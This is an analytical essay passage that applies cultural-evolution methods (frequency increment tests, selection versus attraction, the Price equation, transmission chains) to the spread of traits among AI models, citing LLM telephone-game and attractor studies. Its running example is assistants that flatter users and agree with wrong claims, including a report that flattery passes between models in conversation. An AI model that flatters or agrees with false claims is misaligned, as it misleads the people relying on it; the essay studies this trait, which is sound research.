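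Even pure chance can produce an S-curve. In *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change*, Newberry, Ahern and colleagues (2017) simulated drift and then grouped the results into a few long periods, as people who study old texts usually do. The grouping turned a jagged random path into a smooth S-curve, the kind linguists had often accepted as a sign that something favoured one form over another. So the S-shaped growth of model families on Hugging Face is, by itself, poor evidence of selection.

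An incomplete record causes the opposite mistake. If measurement began when half of the models already had the trait, the slow start is missing, and the upper half of an S-curve looks much like an r-curve.

The curves are also hard to tell apart in the middle. With *m* = 0.1, attraction takes a trait from 30% to 58.7% in five generations. Selection with *s* = 0.27 produces the same rise in the same time, and the two curves are never more than 2.4 percentage points apart. If we test 100 models at each date, the sampling error alone is about 5 points. The two processes differ most early in the curve, but few people measure a trait before it is common enough to notice.

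### Testing a time series against chance

Biologists have similarly had to decide whether a gene variant became more common through selection or drift. *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series* (Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin, 2013) proposed the *frequency increment test* for this. The test needs only the variant's share at a series of dates.

Under drift, the share is as likely to go up as down. The steps tend to be larger when the population is small, when the share is near one half, and when more time passes between measurements. The test therefore divides each step by a quantity that corrects for the last two:

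Yᵢ = (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁) / √(2pᵢ₋₁(1 − pᵢ₋₁)(tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁))

Here pᵢ is the share at date tᵢ. If only drift acts and the share stays away from 0 and 1, these rescaled steps are approximately normally distributed around zero, with variance 1/*N* in a population of size *N*. We don't need to know *N*, because we can estimate it from the scatter of the steps. A t-test then compares the average step with its standard error and gives a P-value, the probability that drift alone would produce an average at least this far from zero.

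Suppose the share of flattering models in six successive generations is 30%, 36%, 39%, 47%, 50% and 58%. All five steps are upward and fairly similar in size, so the average step is about five times its standard error, and the P-value is 0.007. Now suppose the shares are 30%, 45%, 35%, 55%, 45% and 58%. The start and end are the same, but the steps vary so much that the P-value is 0.42. A small population could easily have gone from 30% to 58% this way by chance.

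A low P-value is evidence against drift, but it isn't evidence for selection over attraction, because the test detects any steady push in one direction. For example, the test gives a P-value below 0.001 for the first six values of the attraction curve that starts at 30%, even though all models on that curve have equal fitness by construction.

The best-known application to culture has this limitation. Newberry and colleagues tested 36 English verbs with two past-tense forms, such as "sneaked" and "snuck", in American texts from 1810 to 2009. They rejected drift for six, of which four were moving towards the irregular form ("lit", "woke", "snuck" and "dove") and two towards the regular one ("weaved" and "smelled"). The estimated false-discovery rate was 30%, so one or two of the six rejections are probably mistakes.

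Newberry and colleagues call these six cases selection, but they count any bias in copying as selection, and one of their explanations sounds more like attraction. They note that "dove" became more common along with "drove", whose use increased with the arrival of the car, and that speakers invent irregular forms that rhyme with ones they know. A speaker who has only heard "dived" and produces "dove" by analogy with "drove" is rebuilding the word, like the teller of Sperber's folktale, rather than choosing between two forms she has heard. The example supports Mesoudi's criticism of the study.

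Better statistics don't remove this ambiguity. Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable detection and quantification of selective forces in language change*, estimated the values of *s* and *N* that make an observed series most probable. They state that their *s* covers every factor that could systematically raise or lower a form's frequency, whether cultural, cognitive or internal to the language. When they applied the method to Spanish words, it dated 18th- and 19th-century spelling reforms with good accuracy. Such a reform is more like a company re-instructing its assistant than like selection, but it also appears in the estimates as a change in *s*.

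### Few models and few generations

These tests can at least rule out drift, but doing so takes more data than is usually available for AI models. With only two dates, a researcher can work out how strong selection would have to be to explain the change, but she can't estimate the population size, so she can't tell strong selection in a large population from drift in a small one. Feder and colleagues therefore require at least three dates.

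They used simulated populations of 10,000 to measure the test's power, which is the chance that it detects real selection. Power was substantial when the product *Ns* was above about 10, because weaker selection is hard to distinguish from noise. It fell again when selection was very strong, because the variant reached 100% so early that the later measurements contained no information. If the same rule of thumb holds in small populations, 50 models with an *s* of 0.2 are right at the threshold of 10, and with ten commercial assistants *Ns* is only 2. Newberry and colleagues estimated a similarly low *Ns* of 1.67 for the verb "knit" and could not reject drift (P = 0.76), although they believe that some selection was probably acting on it. For "lit" the estimate was 30.5 and the P-value was 0.003.

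The length of the record determines which strengths of selection are detectable. Feder and colleagues reason that power is greatest when selection has just enough time to bring the variant close to 100%. In a ten-generation record that starts at 50%, this happens when models with the trait leave about a third more descendants per generation than others. If the record starts at 1%, they must leave about twice as many. A ten-generation record is therefore poorly suited to detecting a modest preference for flattery, particularly if flattery is rare at the start.

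Small samples at each date weaken the test further. It remained accurate when Feder and colleagues sampled 500 individuals per date, but with 100 or fewer it became too conservative and lost power. When they applied it to viruses that other researchers had evolved at high temperatures, with samples of ten or fewer, only one mutation gave a significant result, although most were probably beneficial. A survey of the eight or ten leading assistants would have the same problem, except that testing every member of a population removes sampling error and leaves only drift.

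Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, repeated the verb analysis and found that the results also depend on how the texts are grouped. Texts have no generations, so Newberry and colleagues had grouped them into periods with roughly equal numbers of examples. Karjus and colleagues tried other ways of grouping the same data, 13 in all. With most of them, the test identified between three and seven verbs as selected, in line with the original six, but not always the same verbs. "Sneak" was significant in almost all groupings with equal numbers of examples and in none of those with equal numbers of years. Guerrero Montero and colleagues found that their newer method is also sensitive to grouping, which they attribute to the data, because some changes are harder to classify than others. AI models come out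 at irregular intervals and have no common generation either, so anyone who runs such a test on them should report the result for several groupings, such as by quarter and by year.

Simulations by Karjus and colleagues show that grouping results into periods can hide strong selection. They ran populations of 1,000 for 200 generations, starting with the variant at 5%. With *s* = 0.04, the test worked well however they grouped the results. With *s* = 0.1 and only ten periods, it missed selection in more than 90% of the runs. They also constructed a series in which selection first favours a variant and then its rival. The test indicated drift for the whole series, though it would have indicated selection for either half alone. Something similar could happen with flattery if developers encourage it for two years and then train against it.

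In their view, the test is most reliable when the record covers the whole change, the strength of selection stays constant, and each period contains at least about 100 examples. The history of commercial assistants meets none of these conditions well. There are enough open models to meet the last one, if someone tests them for the trait.

Repeated runs can partly make up for a short history. In one of their yeast experiments, Feder and colleagues had data from only two dates for each competition between strains, but they had run each competition at least three times. They therefore applied the test to one step from each run instead of successive steps from a single run. The same approach would work for populations of small models or agents that can be restarted from the same point, and researchers could also choose how common the trait is at the start.

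## Whether selection and attraction compete as explanations

Restarting a population from the same point can show whether selection or attraction changed it, but only if the two are separate processes. Researchers who study human culture disagree about that. Some count selection as a kind of attraction, while others have argued that selection determines the outcome when both operate.

### Two meanings of attraction

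Claidière and colleagues take the first view. They describe a population with a table that has one row and one column for each type of item. Each entry is the average number of new items of the column's type that one item of the row's type adds at the next time step. Their example is an imagined English-speaking community that has borrowed the Latin word "data":

| | New "dar-ta" | New "day-ta" |
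|---|---|---|
| Each "dar-ta" adds | 5 | 4 |
| Each "day-ta" adds | 0.1 | 5 |

Each pronunciation of "data" adds five more of its own kind, so neither is better at reproducing itself. But "day-ta" fits English sounds better, and many people who hear "dar-ta" say "day-ta". "Day-ta" starts at 0.1% of utterances and settles at 86% after 40 steps.

The two growth models for flattery fit the same format:

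| | Each plain model leaves | Each flattering model leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Selection alone (*s* = 0.2) | 1 plain | 1.2 flattering |
| Attraction alone (*m* = 0.1) | 0.9 plain and 0.1 flattering | 1 flattering |

Selection is then the special case in which one type never or rarely turns into another. Claidière and colleagues would ask how much of the attraction is due to selection. They conclude that it is a mistake to ask which of the two matters more.

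The mathematics is right, but the accompanying definition of an attractor is very wide. Claidière and colleagues call any type an attractor if its relative frequency tends to increase, so every trait that spreads steadily is an attractor, whatever made it spread. Acerbi and Mesoudi call this the extended sense of attraction and see little difference between it and cultural evolution in general. They prefer a narrow sense, which covers only changes to a trait as it passes from one person to the next. Lewens similarly objects in *Cultural selection* (2024) that, in the wide sense, even the prominence of the people who display a trait would count as attraction. The narrow sense is also the useful one for AI models, because selection and narrow attraction call for different remedies against flattery and the wide sense covers both.

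The "data" example also shows that the measure of selection depends on what counts as a descendant. Each "dar-ta" adds a total of nine utterances, and each "day-ta" adds 5.1. If every new utterance counts as a descendant, "dar-ta" is the fitter type, and the selection term in the Price equation works against "day-ta" throughout its rise. Claidière and colleagues count only descendants of the parent's own type as reproductive success, which makes the two pronunciations equally successful. Anyone comparing how many descendants flattering and plain models leave should say which count they are using.

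Acerbi and Mesoudi think little is left to argue about once attraction is taken in its narrow sense. Boyd and Richerson's 1985 models already included "guided variation", in which people modify what they have learned, for example by trial and error, and others copy the result without preferring one version to another. If everybody modifies the trait in the same direction, the population converges without any selection. Acerbi and Mesoudi consider this the same as narrow attraction.

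Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, accepts much of this, and agrees that the balance between the two processes is a matter of degree that researchers have to estimate case by case. But he objects that guided variation separates inventing from copying, whereas he thinks the same mental processes do both. Medieval scribes who changed a text were often trying to correct it. Using the same knowledge of the language, they sometimes restored the original word and sometimes replaced it with a wrong one. Morin compares this to a faulty photocopier that makes each copy a little darker than its original. After enough copies of copies the sheet is completely black, and from then on the machine copies it perfectly.

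Retraining could look like faithful copying for the same reason. If it makes every assistant agree with 60% of wrong claims, a parent that already agrees with 60% will have a successor that does too. Someone who saw only this pair would think the successor inherited its rate of agreement, although retraining would have produced the same rate from any parent. The two explanations can be told apart only by looking at parents whose rates are far from 60%.

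### Whether selection overrides attraction

Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd argued in 2002 that when selection and attraction are both present, selection determines the outcome. In their model, as Acerbi and Mesoudi retell it, people's ideas about the moon range from seeing it as a being with intentions to seeing it as a big rock. Mixed ideas are less coherent, so people who learn them shift them towards one extreme or the other. People are also more likely to learn from those who are close to the rock view. As long as at least one person is within reach of the rock view, the whole population ends up there, even if the pull towards the other extreme is much stronger.

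Strong attraction has the same effect as faithful copying. Suppose that after retraining, any assistant that agreed with more than half of wrong claims agrees with 90% of them, and any other assistant agrees with 10%. After one round there are only two kinds of assistant, and each has successors of its own kind. If the 90% assistants leave even slightly more successors, they take over. So selection determines which kind takes over, but only from the two that attraction allows.

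According to Acerbi and Mesoudi, Nicolas Claidière and Dan Sperber replied in 2007 that the result depends on two assumptions. The first is that selection favours exactly the value at an attractor. If users in the example preferred assistants that agree with 70% of wrong claims, the population would still end up at 90%, because retraining would move every 70% assistant there. The second is that no individual ever leaves an attractor. If some do, the outcome depends on the relative strength of selection and attraction.

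In the growth model for flattery, escape can outweigh selection. Suppose a flattering model leaves 1.2 successors for each one that a plain model leaves, but retraining makes a tenth of the flattering model's successors plain. While flattery is rare, it grows by a factor of 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 per generation, and it settles at 40% of models. If retraining makes a fifth of those successors plain, the factor is 0.96 and flattery disappears, even though flattering models still leave more successors.

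A trait's share can also stay constant while selection and retraining both act on it. Selection alone would take flattery to 100%, and retraining alone would take it to zero. At 40%, selection adds 4.4 percentage points in every generation and retraining removes them again, so someone who saw only the constant share might think nothing was acting on the trait.

### Whether attraction rules out selection

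The opposite claim is that a process stops being Darwinian once traits change systematically in transmission. Sperber comes closest to this. In Acerbi and Mesoudi's account, he argued that selection needs low mutation rates, which human cultural transmission cannot achieve. The claim is too strong as a general rule, because genetic mutation is biased too. *Culture without copying or selection* (Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2021) compares "convergent transformation", its term for directed change in transmission, with the mutation biases that biologists study, and nobody concludes from those biases that species don't evolve by selection.

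Attraction weakens selection by degrees. Take again the four models with trait values of 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6 that leave 1, 1, 3 and 3 descendants, and let retraining pull every descendant towards 0.6:

| Share of the gap to 0.6 that retraining closes | New average | New average if all four had left 2 descendants | Difference due to selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
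| Half | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| All of it | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

Selection has no effect only when retraining erases every difference between the parents. For most traits, lightly fine-tuned models are probably near the first row, and models trained from scratch may be near the last.

Acerbi and colleagues studied the extreme case in which there is no selection. In their basic simulation, 100 items start at random points in a square. Each point represents two features of an item, such as the length and width of an arrowhead. At every step, 100 new items replace the old ones. Each new item copies the position of a randomly chosen old item and then shifts a little. The shift is random in direction in some runs and tends towards the centre in others. To add selection, the simulation draws two old items and uses whichever is closer to the centre.

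Shifts towards the centre could, on their own, produce a stable population and keep it stable. Faithful copying could also contribute, but without selection the population held together because of the tendency towards the centre, even when that tendency was weak. This shows what is possible in principle, not how any real tradition works. Acerbi and colleagues also report that selection with faithful copying leaves different traces in the population from convergent transformation. A detailed record might therefore be enough to identify the cause of stability, though stability alone is not.

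Attraction can slow a population's adaptation even when it pushes in the same direction as selection. In one of the simulations by Lo and Zhao, one individual in 10,000 is already well adapted to a changed environment. With selection alone, the population needs an expected 145 generations to reach the 1% threshold. It needs 223 when the other individuals also learn, closing only 1% of their remaining gap per generation. The learners improve enough to remove the well-adapted lineage's advantage before that lineage becomes common, so the population then has to rely on slow learning.

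### A trait that needs both processes

Weak attraction can also be exactly what selection needs. Suppose that no model flatters at first. In each generation, flattering models have the same advantage as before (*s* = 0.2), and then retraining turns one in a thousand of the plain successors into flatterers. The number of generations until more than half of all models flatter depends on which process is present:

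| Attraction | Selection | Generations to pass one half |
|---|---|---|
| *m* = 0.001 | none | 693 |
| none | *s* = 0.2 | never |
| *m* = 0.001 | *s* = 0.2 | 29 |
| *m* = 0.001 in the first generation only | *s* = 0.2 | 39 |
| *m* = 0.001 in the first ten generations only | *s* = 0.2 | 30 |
| *m* = 0.1 | none | 7 |
| *m* = 0.1 | *s* = 0.2 | 5 |

Unlike in Lo and Zhao's slow-learning case, attraction helps here because retraining turns a few plain models completely into flattering ones. Those few get the full advantage at once, and the rest of the population doesn't gradually catch up.

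Any division of the spread in the third row between selection and attraction depends on the method used, because each process multiplies the effect of the other. If we apply the Price equation to every generation and add up the results, the selection terms account for 47.7 of the 50.2 percentage points that flattery gains, or 95%. But flattery would have gained nothing in those 29 generations without attraction, and would have reached 2.9% without selection.

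The answer is clearer if we separate the trait's origin from its increase. Attraction explains why any models were flattering at all, and selection explains why flattery became common. The fifth row supports this division, since switching attraction off after ten generations delays the halfway point by only one generation. But the division depends on how strong attraction and selection are. With *m* = 0.1, attraction accounts for the origin and most of the increase, and selection only shortens the rise from seven generations to five.

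These figures assume a very large population. Among 100 models, *m* = 0.001 produces a new flattering model about once every ten generations, and about two in three of the resulting lines die out, so the first lasting line would take roughly 30 generations on average to appear. In a small population, the timing of a trait's rise may therefore depend more on chance than on selection or attraction.

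Acerbi and Mesoudi divide the explanation of Dracula's fame in a similar way. Attraction may explain why undead beings in general are popular, since they combine familiar and impossible features, which makes them easy to remember and reinvent. Selection is needed to explain why Dracula became more famous than the others. Likewise, attraction might explain why assistants settle on stock metaphors at all, and selection might explain why one particular metaphor is so widespread.

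Selection can also contribute to the origin of a new trait, as Lewens points out, by making the types that easily give rise to it more common. Suppose that one in 1,000 successors of type B is of the better type C, but only one in 100,000 successors of type A is. In a population of 1,000 models that includes ten of type B, type C appears about once every 50 generations. Once selection has raised the number of type B models to 500, type C appears about once every two generations.

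Lewens adds that B need not have spread by selection. His example is a ship's compass with a design so easy to understand that people who see one can work out how to build their own without copying it closely. The design becomes common by attraction, which makes it more likely that somebody will find a better one. He calls this a hybrid explanation. As in an explanation by selection, the number of starting points for improvement grows, but here attraction makes it grow.

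### Changes that developers make on purpose

Some improvements don't need many starting points. In 1875 the telegraph company Western Union gave Thomas Edison a translated report on a telephone built by the German inventor Philipp Reis. Edison quickly sketched alternatives, one of which used a device from his own earlier work. Lewens gives this as a case of descent with modification without a population of competing designs. A company that reads complaints about its assistant flattering users and changes its next assistant is in much the same position as Edison.

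Cultural evolution researchers would probably disagree about whether to call this attraction. Claidière and colleagues count a fisherman imagining how a new hook would work as a constructive process, so they would presumably count the company's decision as one too. Acerbi and colleagues distinguish guided variation, in which learning leads to improvement, from convergent transformation, which requires neither insight nor improvement. The company's decision looks more like guided variation.

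Whether the change is selection depends partly on which models we count as the population. Suppose a company's assistant agrees with 60% of wrong claims. The company trains ten candidate successors whose rates scatter around 60% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and it releases the one with the lowest rate, typically about 52%. If the population is all the candidates, the whole drop belongs in the selection term. If it includes only released models, the drop belongs in the transmission term, because one model has had one successor.

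Acerbi and Mesoudi describe this problem for human culture. If one person has three ideas and another learns only two of them, the ideas have undergone selection, but the second person is also a transformed version of the first. Morin admits that his study of Renaissance portraits has the same ambiguity. Sitters increasingly looked straight at the viewer, which may be selection if we count portraits and transformation if we count painters. For AI models, it is safest to report the calculation for released models and for candidates, if the company has kept the candidates' scores.

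Lo and Zhao treat deliberate change as a third mechanism, "agent-directed evolution". In each generation a lineage produces several variants of its behaviour, an outside evaluator identifies the best, and that variant learns further before it reproduces. If learning closes a tenth of the gap per generation, one variant per generation cuts the time to the 1% threshold from 22 generations to 6.2, and ten variants cut it to 3.9. The agent in their model is the AI system, which decides how many variants to try, but the same equations fit a company that decides how many candidates to train and which tests to use.

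Search in the model combines directed change with a choice among variants, so it is not a third force. With no variants, it reduces to inherited learning. Like learning, search works even when no individual has the new behaviour at the start, so a test of starting frequency would not distinguish developer-directed change from attraction.

Attraction is still worth recording separately from selection, because the two respond differently when a company changes what it wants from its models. Suppose ordinary training produces assistants that agree with 60% of wrong claims, and a company deliberately brings one version down to 20%. It then gives the next version ordinary training. If that version goes back to 60%, then 60% is an attractor and the company's effort produced the 20%. If it stays near 20%, it has inherited the change, perhaps through the old model's weights or outputs.

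Deliberate decisions by separate companies can still produce attraction. If several companies receive the same complaints, or train towards the same public test, their assistants will move in the same direction from different starting points. The complaints or the test would then be the cause of the attraction. To check whether they are the cause, we would have to look at companies that didn't receive the complaints or didn't use the test.

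## Transmission chains, experiments that leave selection out

A transmission chain removes selection by giving every text exactly one descendant. The first participant reads a text and writes a version of it, the second reads only that version and writes another, and so on, as in the game of telephone. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) traces the design to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who used it to study how memories change as people repeatedly reproduce them.

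In a transmission chain, every text has the same fitness, so the selection term in the Price equation is zero. The experimenter also chooses the starting texts, so she can test whether chains that start far apart converge. Chance could still move a chain, but it would usually move repeated chains from the same text in different directions, whereas attraction would bring them to the same place.

### Chains of human learners

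In 2007 Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish analyzed transmission chains made up of Bayesian learners. Such a learner starts with a *prior*, the probability she gives each hypothesis before she has any evidence, and updates it when she hears something. In the model, she then picks a hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities and uses it to produce the evidence for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that each hypothesis eventually turns up with a frequency equal to its prior probability, whatever the first learner believed.

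Suppose that learners who have never heard a certain verb think it 60% likely to be regular. A speaker uses the form she believes in nine times out of ten, and each learner hears her predecessor use the verb once. A learner who hears the regular form now considers the verb regular with a probability of 0.54/(0.54 + 0.04), or 93%. One who hears the irregular form puts it at 0.06/(0.06 + 0.36), or 14%. A speaker who believes in the regular form therefore has a successor who agrees with her 85% of the time, while a speaker who believes in the irregular form has a successor who switches to the regular one 22% of the time. If *p* is the share of chains whose current speaker believes in the regular form, the next share is

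**p′ = 0.2217 + 0.6305p**

If all chains start with the regular form, 85% still have it after one learner and 64% after five. If none do, the figures are 22% and 54%. Both groups approach 60%, which is the prior. Hearing more examples would make each learner copy more faithfully, which would slow convergence but not change the end point.

The end point changes if learners always choose the most probable hypothesis. With the 60% prior, each learner adopts whichever form she hears, and the chains end up half regular. With a 95% prior, she considers the verb regular even after hearing the irregular form, so every chain becomes regular immediately. The end state of a chain can therefore show no sign of a weak bias and make a strong one look stronger than it is.

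Kalish, Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky tested the theory on people that same year. Each participant learned from examples how one quantity depended on another, then predicted one from the other. These predictions became the next participant's examples. Some chains started with a rising line and others with a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs. Most reached a rising straight line within nine learners, including many that had not started with one.

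Hélène Miton, Nicolas Claidière and Hugo Mercier applied the design to bloodletting in 2015. They searched ethnographic records and found the practice in many unrelated cultures, for different ailments and with different methods. They then ran chains with participants in the United States, where doctors no longer bleed their patients. Stories about bloodletting survived longer in the chains than stories about some other common therapies. In another experiment, a story about an accidental cut could turn into one about bloodletting. This second result is more useful here, because selection alone can't produce a trait that no starting text has.

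### The telephone game with language models

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) replaced the human participants with language models. They used six models: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, two sizes of Llama 3 from Meta, and Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B from Mistral. Each chain had 50 steps, and at each step a new copy of the model saw only an instruction and the previous text. The instruction was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it.

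The starting texts were five scientific abstracts, ten news articles and five social media comments. Perez and colleagues ran each text five times with every model and instruction, which makes 1,800 chains. They measured four properties of every text:

- *Toxicity* is a classifier's probability that the text is rude or disrespectful.
- *Positivity* runs from −1 to 1 and depends mainly on how positive or negative the words are.
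- *Difficulty* is an estimate of the years of schooling a reader needs.
- *Length* is the number of characters.

One starting text was a veteran's angry comment to someone who had sneered at his combat experience. After 50 rounds of rephrasing by GPT-3.5, the writer was still ending the friendship over the insults, but in calmer words. When the model was told to take inspiration from the text instead, the result after 50 rounds was an appeal for genuine human connection. When it was told to continue the text, the result after 50 rounds was a tribute to a dead friend.

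A single chain like this can't establish that an attractor exists. In an earlier simulation, reported in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024) found that the stories in one 50-step chain stayed similar to each other from generation 14 to generation 41. They suggested that this might be an attractor, but that chain alone couldn't show whether a different first story would have led to similar stories.

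The telephone-game study therefore compared chains with different starting values. For each model, instruction and property, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line to the 100 chains:

**final value = I + s × initial value**

The attractor is the value *x* that would come out of the chain unchanged, so *x* = *I* + *sx*, which gives *x* = *I*/(1 − *s*). If *I* is 0.32 and *s* is 0.2, the attractor is 0.32/0.8 = 0.4. A text that starts at 0.9 comes out at 0.5, and one that starts at 0.1 comes out at 0.34. A second chain would bring them to 0.42 and 0.388, because each chain leaves a fifth of the distance to 0.4.

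The *strength* of the attractor is 1 − *s*, here 0.8. At a strength of 1, the starting text has no influence on the final value, and at 0, differences between starting texts survive in full. As a check, Perez and colleagues fitted the line to only the first ten steps and compared its predictions with the texts after 50 steps. By eye, the texts had moved in the predicted directions.

Attractor strengths measured on chains of different lengths aren't comparable. If the pull is the same at every step, a slope of 0.2 over 50 steps corresponds to about 0.97 per step. A ten-step chain with the same model would have a slope of 0.72, so the measured strength would be 0.28 instead of 0.8. The attractor's position can still be compared across chain lengths.

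All 72 combinations of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition. That is less impressive than it sounds, because any slope between 0 and 1 counts, however close to 1. The differences in strength are more informative:

| Stronger attractor | Weaker attractor | Difference in strength (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Rephrase | 0.22 to 0.42 |
| Continue | Take inspiration | 0.08 to 0.28 |
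| Take inspiration | Rephrase | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| Toxicity | Positivity | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| Toxicity | Length | 0.24 to 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | 0.07 to 0.35 |

A 95% credible interval is a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true difference, given the data and the statistical model. Llama 3 70B also had weaker attractors than GPT-3.5, the smaller Llama 3 and Mixtral.

The strength of the attractors seems to depend most on how much freedom the instruction allows. When Perez and colleagues told the smaller Llama 3 to make changes that ranged from "very minor" to "radical", more freedom made the attractors stronger for every property except length. An attractor therefore depends on the instruction as well as the model, and a model that copies almost faithfully in one use may pull text strongly toward an attractor in another.

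*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) raises a related worry about a telephone game in which agents were told to pass on messages "as accurately as possible". This instruction may make the messages look more stable than they otherwise would. The paper's rerun with GPT-3.5 therefore added two conditions, one in which agents simply relay the message and one in which they try to be inaccurate.

Training also moves attractors. Perez and colleagues compared Mixtral and Llama 3 70B with their base versions, which had not been trained to follow instructions. This post-training lowered the attractor for length and raised the one for difficulty. The attractor for toxicity stayed in about the same place, but its pull became stronger.

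### Two weaknesses in the measurement

A straight line can describe only one attractor, but with both Llama models, the positivity of the final texts formed two clusters. Suppose that half the chains end at −0.8 and the other half at 0.8, whatever their starting texts. The fitted line would be flat at zero, and the method would report a full-strength attractor at 0, although no text ended there. The smaller Llama 3 had a lower positivity attractor than four of the other five models, but this could be because more of its chains ended in the low-positivity cluster, rather than because its typical text was slightly less positive. A plot of the final values would help distinguish these explanations.

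The statistical comparison of positions is also largely uninformative about length and difficulty. Perez and colleagues found no credible differences between models for either property. But nearly all the intervals are about 5.5 units wide, which is the width two standard normal priors give without any data, so the data probably had almost no influence on them. For length, a range of a few characters is also tiny compared with the texts, and the raw results differ clearly between models. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 shortened texts on average, while Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini lengthened them.

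### Chains in which models train on models

In the telephone game, the models stay the same and only the text changes, so it tests what models do to texts and provides little evidence about what happens to the models. A chain in which each model trains on the previous model's output is a closer analogue of a lineage.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports such a chain with Llama 2. Model collapse is the loss of variety when models learn from text that earlier models wrote. Five runs, which differed only in random seed, became more alike over ten generations. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, which is 0 for identical distributions, fell from 0.042 to 0.019. All five ended with regular word forms, mostly subject–verb–object order and fewer kinds of sentence construction. The paper interprets this end state as the model's prior over language, in the sense of Griffiths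 and Kalish. But the runs were already similar at the start, so the experiment shows that they didn't drift apart, but not that lineages with different starting points would converge. The interpretation also assumes that the model behaves like a learner that samples from its updated beliefs. Perez and colleagues avoid assuming that language models have priors.

A steady change along a chain can also come from chance. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes lineages of simple models that predict each word from the two before it. The lineages started from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Melville's *Moby-Dick*, and rare words disappeared over the generations. A formula for pure drift with no adjustable parameters predicted the loss. Fresh human text restored the missing words, as migrants bring lost variants back into a population. The loss agrees with Gilestro's calculation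 that finite samples lose diversity.

Drift shrinks the vocabulary in every run, so a similar amount of variety across runs is weak evidence of attraction. It is better evidence if the same words survive across runs, though common words survive more often by chance alone. Comparing the results with the drift formula can separate attraction from chance if the sample sizes are known.

### Whether developers' models share attractors

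Attraction makes model families more alike only if they have the same attractor. Suppose that retraining changes the rate at which one company's assistant agrees with wrong claims from *x* to 0.32 + 0.2*x*, and another company's from *x* to 0.56 + 0.2*x*. If both assistants start at 0.5, attraction moves them apart, to 0.42 and 0.66 after one round and eventually to 0.4 and 0.7.

If the two companies instead took turns training on each other's output, the first would settle at 0.45 and the second at 0.65. With a simple pull like this, a mixed chain always ends between the two attractors. Perez and colleagues ran mixed chains of Mistral-7B and the smaller Llama 3, and the attractor was often, but not always, between those of the single-model chains. The attractors of two models therefore don't reliably predict where a mixed chain will settle.

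Toxicity is the clearest case of a shared attractor. The texts ended with toxicity near zero for all six models, and the credible intervals limit the differences between models to less than 0.01. Since the base versions of Mixtral and Llama 3 70B ended at about the same level, Perez and colleagues suggest that developers may already have filtered toxic text out of the training data. If so, the models share this attractor because several companies deliberately made the same choice.

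Studies of paraphrasing seem to disagree about whether models share attractors. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. The wording soon alternated between two forms, so each version resembled the one two steps earlier. This resemblance was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B, on a scale where 1 is exact repetition. The alternation continued when Wang and colleagues switched among four models from three developers within a chain, and they concluded that different models gravitate towards the same statistical optimum.

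Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, ran 50 rounds and found cycles that differed by model. Given the sentence "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "begin" and "start", while Llama 3.1 8B alternated between a story that "commences" with a prologue and a narrative that "begins" with one. So models can share the tendency to fall into a cycle but cycle through different wordings. The mixed chains of Wang and colleagues don't contradict this, because a mixed chain has only one text at a time, so its stability doesn't show where each model would have gone alone.

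The two studies also differ in whether they kept selection out. At every step, Wang and colleagues generated ten candidate paraphrases and passed on only the one to which the model gave the highest probability. As with a company's candidate models, there is selection if we count all the candidates but none if we count only the texts passed on. Geng and colleagues generated a single output per step. Their chains quickly entered short cycles when the model always picked the most probable next word, but produced many more distinct sentences before repeating when words were sampled at random. A strong preference for the most probable output may therefore create much of the apparent attraction.

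None of these later studies repeats the regression from the telephone game, so its estimates of strength and position still cover only models from 2023 and 2024. The evidence for newer models comes mostly from dialogues, which are not transmission chains because both speakers see the earlier conversation and a feature can build up over the exchange.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns. The debates began in a similar style, but each model ended in a distinct one. When two different models debated, they ended on average 23.6% closer together than when they debated their own copies, so most of the difference remained. Models also flattered more when their partner was Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5, so flattery can pass from one model to another within a conversation.

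Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, let copies of seven models talk freely for 60 messages. Four of the models, from four developers, drifted into spiritual and symbolic language, a state Anthropic first reported in its Claude models and called "spiritual bliss". Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the four, so it behaved more like models from other developers than like Haiku. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also warn that models with common training data and recipes are not independent samples. The same drift in models from four developers is therefore weaker evidence than four independent results would be, though shared data could itself create a shared attractor.

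### Attraction in the laboratory and outside it

A chain can show that attraction is enough to produce a change, but not that selection was absent when the same change happened among commercial models. Suppose that in a chain of retrained models, a tenth of the plain models become flatterers each generation. Starting from 1%, flattery would reach 28% after three generations. If surveys of real assistants also found 28%, attraction at the laboratory rate would be enough to explain it. But the share would also reach 28% if attraction were only half as strong among real assistants and flattering models left 1.75 times as many descendants as plain ones.

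A mismatch is more informative. If the real share had risen from 1% to 60% in those three generations, attraction at the laboratory rate would account for less than half of the rise. The rest could come from selection, borrowing, deliberate changes by developers or stronger attraction than the experiment reproduced.

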